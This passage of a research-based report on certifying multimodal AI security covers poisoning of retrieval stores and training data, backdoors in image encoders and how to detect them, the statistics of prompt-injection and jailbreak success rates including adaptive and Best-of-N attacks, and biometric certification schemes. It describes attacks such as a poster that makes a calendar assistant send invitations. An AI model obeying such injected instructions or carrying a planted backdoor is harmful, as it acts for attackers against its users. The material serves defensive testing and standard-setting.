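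In the strongest attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), the attacker's false entry ranked first in more than 90% of searches, compared with 0.4% for the correct entry. The model then always gave the attacker's answer, "Sorry". This attacker had access to the models that ranked the entries and wrote the answers. An attacker with access only to the search model still got the false entry ranked first 88.8% of the time.

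High rates like these can depend on what the attacker knows about future questions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks assume the attacker has seen the users' questions and can tailor entries to them. The paper studies attacks that work without that knowledge, because a patient's future X-ray is hard to predict. But an operator who finds a poisoned entry in a store can delete it, without the retraining that a poisoned model may need.

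### What a random sample can find

The obvious way to look for poison is to have people inspect part of the data. If a share p of the pairs is poisoned and an inspector checks n random pairs, the probability of seeing at least one poisoned pair is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies the shares from the experiments above to a dataset of 400 million pairs, except in the last row, which uses the number 250 from the text experiments.

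| Poisoned pairs | Share of the data | Chance that a sample of 4,000 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.01% | 33% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025% | 1% | 1.2 million |
| 400 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 3 million |
| 250 | 0.00006% | 0.25% | 4.8 million |

One person would need several days to check 4,000 pairs, and would most likely miss even the backdoor in the first row. If all 4,000 are clean, that shows with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.075% of the data is poisoned. That limit is more than seven times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed.

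The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned pair. A picture of a dog with a caption about basketball is easy to spot, but the attack in *CBV* keeps poisoned samples visually similar to clean ones. In a clean-label attack, the caption is also correct, because the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already show the target. If the inspector recognises one poisoned pair in ten, the 33% in the first row falls to 4%.

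Inspectors can improve their chances of finding poisoned data by choosing where to look. Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. This greatly narrows the search, but only for attacks that use expired domains.

### Hashes, signatures and source records

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes every picture's hash, the downloading software can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops the expired-domain attack if the pictures were genuine when the maintainer computed the hashes.

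Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, who then published image hashes for six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. Carlini's team also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

Requiring pictures to match their original hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. A developer who enforces this requirement therefore loses more than 60% of the available pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can compute a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

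An assessor would also have to check what the hashes cover and whether anyone uses them. One LAION release had hashes of the web addresses and captions, which don't protect the pictures. Two older face datasets included hashes of the pictures, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes.

For models, the equivalent is a digital signature, which lets anyone check that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signatures for models and datasets, along with bills of materials, which list the components of a system, but they don't report measurements of how well these work. A signature should stop someone from passing off a tampered copy of OpenAI's CLIP as the original, which is how an attack like BadVision could spread.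 It wouldn't help if the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or was the attacker.

Source records, which list where each item came from and when it was collected, are more useful after someone discovers poisoned data. If a domain turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the records to find every picture from it and every model trained on those pictures. An assessor can check that the records exist and match the files, but the records don't show whether the pictures are harmless.

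### Filters for training data

The simplest content filters remove duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis note that an attacker can evade them by adding a little random noise to the picture or changing a few words in the caption. Other filters use an existing encoder to remove pairs whose picture and caption don't match. These can catch crude false captions but not clean-label attacks, where the picture and caption match. The developer also has to run the filter on the pictures as downloaded, because a check made at collection can't detect a picture that somebody swapped later.

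Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a better signal in the vectors a model produces after training on the suspect data. Pictures with the same trigger have vectors that are close together but far from all the others. In a random batch of about 1,000 pictures, a poisoned picture usually has no other poisoned picture near it, so its nearest neighbours are unusually distant. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares a picture's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

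The table shows how well this score worked for two types of image encoder. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Encoder | Poisoned share | Attack success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Clean-label patch | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 97.1% |
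| Targeted poisoning | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Patch | ViT-B-16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label patch | ViT-B-16 | 0.07% | 19% | 71.5% |
| Targeted poisoning | ViT-B-16 | 0.01% | 100% | 98.5% |

The weak result in the fifth row is less worrying because that attack mostly failed. Huang and colleagues suggest training a ResNet-50 just to clean the data, which can then be used to train any other encoder. Older methods did much worse. One scored 28% on the first attack, which means it rated poisoned pairs as safer than clean ones.

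After the team discarded the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained the model, most of the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. In a dataset of three million pairs with 300 poisoned ones, that means discarding 300,000 pairs, at least 99.9% of them harmless, so a flagged pair is weak evidence that anyone attacked the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly suffered, partly because the filter also removed junk such as notices that a picture was no longer available.

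The scan took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the model it needs took about 100 processor hours. An attacker who knows about the filter could also try to make poisoned pairs resemble their neighbours.

The filter also found a backdoor that was probably accidental. Conceptual Captions contained 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a small pattern from a public model trained on a larger, related dataset, and this pattern made the model label 98.9% of test pictures as that cake.

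### Searching a finished model for triggers

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can examine the model. A trigger search tries to reconstruct the pattern that sets off a backdoor. It treats a picture with a trigger as

x' = m·D + (1 − m)·x

where x is the original picture, D is the pattern, and m is a mask that is 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. For each possible label, software looks for the smallest mask and pattern that turn many different pictures into that label. Most labels need a large pattern. If a tiny one is enough for "banana", the model may have a backdoor.

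An encoder has no labels, so the DECREE method searches for a small pattern that gives many different pictures nearly the same vector. It divides the pattern's size by the largest possible size and treats a ratio below 0.1 as a probable backdoor. In Liu and Zhang's tests, DECREE caught an older attack on both encoders but missed BadVision. The two BadVision encoders scored 0.22 and 0.50, close to the scores of clean encoders, because the attackers had trained them to resist this kind of search.

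The largest research effort on such methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger searches arguably the programme's most successful approach, though they need a lot of computing. The main alternative is to look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. This is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

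The report also gives results from a competition to identify triggers in an image classifier. Four patch triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time, while eight everyday objects, such as a fork or a carrot, worked only 18% to 43%. An attacker who chooses an ordinary object to avoid detection may therefore get a less reliable backdoor, at least in a classifier like this one.

Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because a trigger could be almost any text, an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. In a more successful experiment, researchers took 40 language models with planted backdoors and trained a simple detector to recognise from a model's internal vectors when a backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 1 is perfect. But they had to know the trigger to train the detector, so it couldn't have found an unknown backdoor.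 The average score was lower, at 0.865, for backdoors trained to produce their output at a random point after the trigger instead of immediately.

A trigger search can also find patterns that nobody planted, like the birthday cake. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. They arise when a model learns a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model, but the trigger is still a security problem.

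According to the report, removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat but could not guarantee that the model was clean. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded encoder is probably better off replacing the encoder than trying to repair it.

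## Why is resistance to attack hard to test?

Testers can prove that a system is vulnerable with one successful attack, but they cannot prove that it is safe, however many attacks fail. The measured success rate depends on which attacks they try, how many times they try each one and how they decide whether it worked. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the product may change within weeks. A pass mark therefore means little unless the standard also specifies how much effort testers must put into the attacks.

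### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose an assessor shows the calendar assistant 300 posters with injected instructions, and every attack fails. If each attack has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If every attack attempt in a test fails, the 95% upper bound on the attack's true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 failures, the bound is 1%, because a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were higher. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures.

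This bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. The 300 posters might be 30 tricks in ten fonts each. If the font makes little difference, the test amounts to about 30 attempts, and the bound is closer to 10%. Testers also can't draw a random sample of future attacks, because nobody has a list of them all.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. Their version of a threat model also includes the distribution of attack goals. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities.

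The same defence can get very different test results against different sets of attacks. In text-only tests by Azarafrooz, two detectors lost about half their ability to catch attacks when the test switched to attacks that were each visible only across several sessions.

### Attackers who study the defence

Real attackers find out why an attack failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

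Their automated attacks run in a loop. Software proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to propose better ones. The table shows three defences against prompt injection for which the team gives rates for both a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive one.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
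| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time with only a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the instruction to make it probably came from the returned data, and MELON flags the call. The automated search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. Once the attacker knew the design, the search found injections that included an instruction to ignore them if the model was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

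Human attackers did better than automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively broke every scenario.

The team deliberately gave its attackers a lot of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attackers could see the filter's confidence score. Someone who prints a poster has neither, and all the attacks tested were text, so the 96% figure doesn't predict what would happen on the street. But the results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security.

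Image and sound inputs may make a system easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, but similar methods reliably broke defences for image classifiers.

### A 1% success rate over 100 tries

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. The tries can come from different people. If 100 people photograph the poster and each assistant has an independent 1% chance of following it, the chance that at least one sends the invitation is also 63%.

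Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how effective simple repetition can be as an attack. Their software altered a harmful request at random, sent it to the model and repeated this until the model complied or the attempts ran out. For text, it scrambled letters and capitalised some at random. For images, it wrote the request in varying fonts, colours and positions, and for audio, it changed a recording's speed, pitch, volume and background noise.

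Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked once in plain text. It complied with 41% when given up to 100 altered versions of each request, and with 78% when given up to 10,000. The table compares modalities at 7,200 tries unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 49% | 25% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% (10,000 tries) | 33% | No audio input |

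Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between the columns are still useful. Text was the weakest modality for GPT-4o and audio for Gemini, so an assessor can't test one modality and assume that the others are safer.

Hughes and colleagues also found that a successful prompt worked again only about 20% of the time. This makes it harder to repeat an assessment, which needs to be repeatable. A second assessor who tries a correctly reported attack five times has about a one-in-three chance of failing every time.

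One attack can also score higher than another just because it was allowed more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 responses per request, while GCG was allowed one. With 392 responses, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

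Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, although with a different grader.

### Why the simple formula often overestimates

The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from a Gray Swan benchmark that show how wrong this assumption can be.

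| Attempts | Measured success rate | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Two assistants can get the same score on a single-try test but differ in how well they resist repeated attacks. Suppose each is tested on 100 tasks, and a single attack attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If the first assistant has a 1% chance of failing on each try in every task, an attacker who gets 100 tries per task will succeed in about 63 tasks. If the second has a 10% chance of failing on each try in ten tasks and no chance in the rest, the attacker will succeed in those ten tasks, and more tries won't increase that number.

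Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. They try each request n times and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' success rates. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is:

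A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^a

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are very hard to jailbreak. If 60% of the requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000 tries. In the experiments, predictions based on 100 tries missed the success rate at 1,000 tries by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

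Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse with repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a method called ADV-LLM on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A buyer who compares products by their single-try rates could similarly misjudge which one better resists repeated attacks.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent *a* grows slowly with the number of tries rather than staying constant, so a formula fitted to a short test would underestimate a very persistent attacker. His model predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on up to 100, and the predictions held with two different automatic graders. He tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to their internal text vectors. Neither approach covers attackers who learn from each failure, so an assessor should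 treat such predictions as the minimum success rate to expect from a skilled attacker.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

A test with thousands of attempts needs an automatic grader, which is usually another language model, and the grader makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = t · r + f · (1 − r)

- r is the true success rate.
- t is the share of real successes that the grader recognises.
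- f is the share of failed attacks that the grader wrongly counts as successes.

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the grader has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first system's answers but t = 90% and f = 30% on the second's, since both pairs give the same overall accuracy.

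False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare, as they should be in a good product. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of those successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks. The measured success rate is then about 2.9%, and most of the reported successes are errors. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a safe system has a 63% chance of being marked as failing at least once in 100 tries.

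*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced selection of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did little better than guessing. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack but came last after a correction for false alarms. Combining several graders didn't fix these errors, because the graders often made the same ones.

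"Little better than guessing" probably overstates how bad automatic graders are in general. People labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals, the easiest cases to grade. The finding is still serious for security tests, because flagged answers determine the success rate. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing every flagged answer by hand.

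The test items can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 requests labelled harmful and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

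Attacks on tools are easier to grade than harmful answers. In the poster example, ordinary software can check whether the assistant sent an invitation to an address the user never named, and two assessors can look at the same log. A person or a model still has to judge whether a description of a picture is false or a summary is misleading.

### How many combinations does a small test plan contain?

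Attacks can reach a multimodal product by many routes, and the success rate may differ between them. A modest test plan for the calendar assistant might cover the following.

- **Modality:** text, image, audio or video (4)
- **Entry point:** an uploaded file, a web page, an incoming message, or the live camera and microphone (4)
- **Attacker access:** one blind attempt, repeated attempts with visible replies, or a copy of the model (3)
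- **Goal:** an unauthorised tool call, leaked data, a false answer or forbidden content (4)

That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. Some make no sense, such as typed text through a microphone, but an attack can also be split between two modalities, which adds more. Four modalities form six pairs, so counting both single modalities and pairs gives 10 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 480 combinations.

Showing that the success rate is below 1% in each of the 192 combinations would take 300 failed attacks per combination, or 57,600 in total. If the assessor spreads 300 attacks over the whole plan, most combinations get only one or two. A single failed attack gives almost no information about a combination, because the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 95%.

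Testers of ordinary software often shorten such plans by choosing combinations so that every pair of choices occurs together at least once. Here, 16 combinations are enough. This works well for accidental faults, which usually depend on only one or two conditions, but an attacker deliberately looks for combinations that were not tested.

Averages can hide large differences between combinations. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. In the screen-reading test described earlier, the same model failed 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

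### How test results go out of date

A developer can change the model, the filters or the instructions in the prompt after a test without changing the product's name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice, so nobody could repeat the experiment later.

Safeguards alone can change the result considerably. In another article, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards, and 2.09% with them. A company that builds on the model without the safeguards can't rely on the lower figure. Attacks on the older Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate for coding, but the newer model isn't necessarily weaker, since it may have faced harder attacks or a harder environment.

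Minor settings, such as temperature, can also affect resistance to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models with 49 sampling settings. The single-try success rate stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose clearly as the settings became more random. A developer who raises the temperature to make answers more varied could therefore weaken the product against persistent attackers, and a quick retest with single tries might miss the change.

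Test results also become outdated when the product stays the same, because attackers invent new techniques. A certificate should therefore give the date, the attacks used, and the exact versions of the model, filters and prompt. It is harder to decide how much has to change before a retest is necessary. Retesting after every adjustment would be expensive, but a small edit to the prompt can affect how the model responds to a photograph.

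### Public test sets and private ones

A developer may train on a public test set, deliberately or because the training data happen to include it. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

A test set can also become too easy. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that a new injection benchmark replaced Gray Swan's older one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The Opus 4.5 rates above predate the replacement, so any difference between them and newer rates could reflect the change of test as well as progress in the models.

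If a test is kept private, as Gray Swan does with its tracker, a second assessor can't repeat it and a developer who fails can't easily dispute the verdict. One compromise is to publish the method for making attacks and a few examples, while an independent laboratory keeps the test items private and replaces them regularly. Anthropic did part of this by keeping the 129 web environments in its Opus 4.8 browser test out of training, according to VentureBeat. New environments are less useful if the attacks in them rely on familiar tricks.

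### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into misusing its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable. He advises developers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

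Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. In response to the objection that no security fix is perfect, he points to parameterised queries, a defence for databases. Programmers can correct any mistake they make with these queries and be fully protected again. If the queries worked only 99% of the time, he argues, no online activity that relies on those databases would be safe.

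However, measured attack success rates have fallen quickly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for two Claude models released within months of each other. The rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5 on one attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's report on Opus 5, though optimistic, noted OpenAI's admission that a full solution may never come. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

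These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the value of a lower success rate depends on the attacker. Suppose 10,000 people photograph the poster. Reducing the success rate from 0.5% to 0.2% cuts the number of assistants that follow its instructions from about 50 to about 20, which is a real benefit. But if one attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts on a single company's assistant, the same reduction lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99% to 86%, which hardly helps the company.

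Willison's standard of a complete fix is the right one for an action that must never happen, such as an unauthorised bank transfer. On present evidence, no training method or filter meets that standard, so ordinary software has to limit what the model can do. Under a simple rule that David C mentions, a model that processes someone's content drops to that person's privileges. An assistant that has just read a stranger's poster could then not send invitations from the user's account, because the stranger has no right to do so. This is awkward for an assistant meant to act on posters, and a product would probably have to ask the user to confirm each invitation.

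### What follows for a pass mark?

Requiring "no successful attacks" rewards weak testing, even though it sounds like the strictest possible pass mark. If 1% of attacks on a product succeed, it will pass a test of 50 independent attacks about 60% of the time and a test of 300 about 5% of the time. A supplier who wants the certificate would prefer the shorter test, with well-known attacks.

A standard works better if it limits the upper bound on the attack success rate, rather than the observed rate, and fixes the attacker's number of tries. Suppose a committee wants an attacker with 100 tries to succeed less than 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the single-try success rate has to be below about 0.01%, and showing that takes around 30,000 attacks without a success. Few assessors could run that many for one combination of modality, entry point, access and goal, let alone for 192.

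The grader's error rate also limits how strict a test can be. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successful, even a product that resists every attack will usually fail a test that allows only 1% of attacks to succeed. People then have to review the flagged cases, or the test has to use outcomes that software can read from a log.

A pass mark can still help compare products or catch a version that is worse than the last one, provided the attacks, number of tries, settings and grader stay the same. The share of attacks that can be allowed to succeed should depend on what a successful attack can do. A 1% rate may be acceptable if the attack creates a wrong calendar entry that the user can delete, but not if it makes a payment. For payments, testing that the software always asks for confirmation takes less work and is more convincing than 30,000 failed attacks on the model.

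## How do existing security schemes test against human attackers?

Two established fields certify products even though attackers keep inventing new attacks. Laboratories that test face, fingerprint and voice recognition measure how often fakes get through. Evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying IT products, estimate how much effort a successful attack takes. Neither kind of certification guarantees that a product is unbeatable. Standards for multimodal AI could borrow much from both, but one malicious picture can be used against thousands of people's assistants, and AI products may change faster than laboratories can retest them.

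### Fakes in front of a sensor

In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a printed photo of a phone's owner. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (30107-3, 2023) sets out how to test systems against such fakes and report the results. The certification schemes that use it set the pass limits.

The standard groups fakes by recipe. Gelatin fingerprints that a laboratory makes in the same way from ten people's fingers are one kind of fake (a "species", in the standard's terms), and silicone ones are another. Two error rates describe how well a detector works:

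- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of presentations of one kind of fake that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly treats as attacks.

If a laboratory shows a face system 150 printed photos and the detector accepts 6 of them, the APCER for printed photos is 4%. If real users present their faces 300 times and the detector rejects them 12 times, the BPCER is also 4%. Testers need both rates because a detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of 0%. Prompt injection filters also need to be tested for both kinds of error, since a filter that blocks most attacks can also stop an agent from finishing its work.

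An example in the standard shows why a system's lowest detection rate for any kind of fake matters more than its average. Testers present ten kinds of fake to two systems, 100 times each. System 1 detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of each kind. An attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get past System 1 every time, so System 1 would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that kind.

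For a given level of attacker, the standard therefore defines the error rate as the rate for the kind of fake that succeeds most often. Test reports on AI assistants could do the same by giving the worst rate among attacks such as printed instructions, resized images and computed perturbations.

### FIDO's pass limits

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passwordless login standards, uses these methods to decide whether a product passes or fails. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes, one for biometric components in login devices and one for software that compares a selfie with an identity document.

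In both, the laboratory recruits 15 people and makes 14 kinds of fake of each person, 210 fakes in all. It tries each fake ten times, for 150 tries per kind and 2,100 in total. A try counts as an error if the complete system accepts the fake as the person it imitates.

Six of the 14 kinds of attack must be Level A, meaning a layperson can prepare them in less than a day. One example is a printed photo from social media. The other eight must be Level B, which take up to a week and some skill to prepare. For faces, these include paper masks and videos in which the person moves and blinks. Level C attacks, such as silicone masks, require an expert and aren't part of the test.

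| Programme | Limit for each kind of fake | Errors allowed in 150 tries | Limit for all kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login components, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Login components, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote face verification, both levels | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 errors in 2,100 tries |

A product that accepted ten fakes of every kind would meet the limit for each kind, but its 140 errors would exceed the combined limit in the last row.

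These limits are lenient compared with what people may expect of a certified product. Ten errors in 150 tries is 6.7%, but the true rate could be about 11% even if the tries were independent. FIDO only counts errors when it tests with fakes, although it allows for this kind of uncertainty when it measures how often a system rejects genuine users. In that test, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to stay below 5% or 7%.

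FIDO also requires remote face verification to stop after five tries, though laboratories normally switch this limit off for the test. An attacker whose fake works 7% of the time would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five independent tries, and almost a 100% chance with no limit. The limit, a counter in ordinary software, therefore makes the certified product safer than the detector alone.

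iBeta, an American test laboratory, sets a much stricter limit in its own Level 2 test. According to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the test involved 750 presentations using five kinds of fake and allowed only 1% to succeed. The fakes typically included silicone and latex masks, and the materials for each kind could cost up to $300. A buyer who reads that a product "passed testing to the ISO standard" therefore needs to know which limit and which fakes the laboratory used.

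FIDO's rules also deal with two problems that AI testers face. Laboratories must tailor four of the eight Level B kinds of fake to the product's technology, so a certificate doesn't depend only on stock attacks. A central office at FIDO approves each laboratory's choice of fakes and checks that laboratories use roughly equivalent ones. However, laboratories must give the maker the recipes for the fakes well before the test, so the maker can prepare for those particular fakes.

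The limits have changed over time. A draft from January 2018 required error rates below 20% for most kinds of fake and below 50% for all of them. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, added the 15% level in 2021, and added deepfake videos to the test in 2023. A committee for AI security could likewise start with a limit that existing products can meet and tighten it later.

Some login devices combine biometrics, such as face and voice. To test these under FIDO's scheme, the laboratory has to make fakes for every modality. If the device always collects all the modalities before deciding, the laboratory presents all the fakes together. An attacker could also fake one modality and use their own face or voice for the other, but FIDO mentions this mixed attack only as a possible future test.

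### False video in place of the camera's signal

Biometrics specialists use "injection attack" to mean bypassing the camera and feeding a photo or video directly into the software, for example through a program that imitates a webcam. This differs from prompt injection because the video shows the wrong face rather than containing an instruction. The same attack could work against an assistant that relies on a live camera.

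The FIDO Alliance requires only documentation for these attacks. The maker has to describe its protections, and the laboratory checks the description. FIDO says future drafts may include break-in attempts by the laboratory.

Europe has gone further with CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification that CEN approved for provisional use, at first for three years. It excludes attacks with physical fakes, according to the scope of the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), so a face system needs tests for both injection attacks and physical fakes.

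Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, summarises the specification's three levels. Level 1 requires only a statement that the product meets minimum technical requirements. Level 2 requires tests with at least 10 kinds of false media and 2 ways of feeding them in. Level 3 requires at least 15 kinds and 3 ways. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported in June that iBeta had begun testing up to Level 3 and that an international version was planned for 2027.

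That version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), dates from April 2025, so details may have changed. Under the draft, evaluators look for an attack that works once and then try to repeat it at least once, rather than estimating an error rate for attacks as FIDO does. If they succeed, they score how difficult the attack was, and the product fails if the difficulty is at or below the level it was supposed to withstand.

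The draft gives evaluators 25 person-days for Level 2 and at least 30 for Level 3, including preparation and the report. They also have to run at least 300 transactions with genuine users. The draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of these, so it can't pass by blocking nearly everyone.

### How evaluators score an attack

The idea of scoring difficulty comes from the Common Criteria. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 describes how evaluators apply them. An evaluation starts from a security target, a document that states what the product protects, which threats it must withstand and which security functions it uses. For the calendar assistant, the security target would be much like the threat model for the poster. CEN (2026) has adopted the same kind of document for biometric products in another technical specification, CEN/TS 18212-1, along with three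 assurance levels (basic, substantial and high).

Makers have an incentive to write a narrow security target that leaves out awkward threats. To counter this, the ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks requires the evaluator to confirm that the target covers all existing threats and to try some attacks that the target doesn't list.

Evaluators then look for weaknesses and score each successful attack by the time, expertise, product knowledge, equipment and access it takes, giving more points to more difficult attacks. Under the draft, they score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of using it on a victim, add the two scores, and place the total in one of five bands.

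| Total points | Difficulty of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | No rating |
| 10 to 19 | Basic |
| 20 to 29 | Enhanced basic |
| 30 to 39 | Moderate |
| 40 or more | High |

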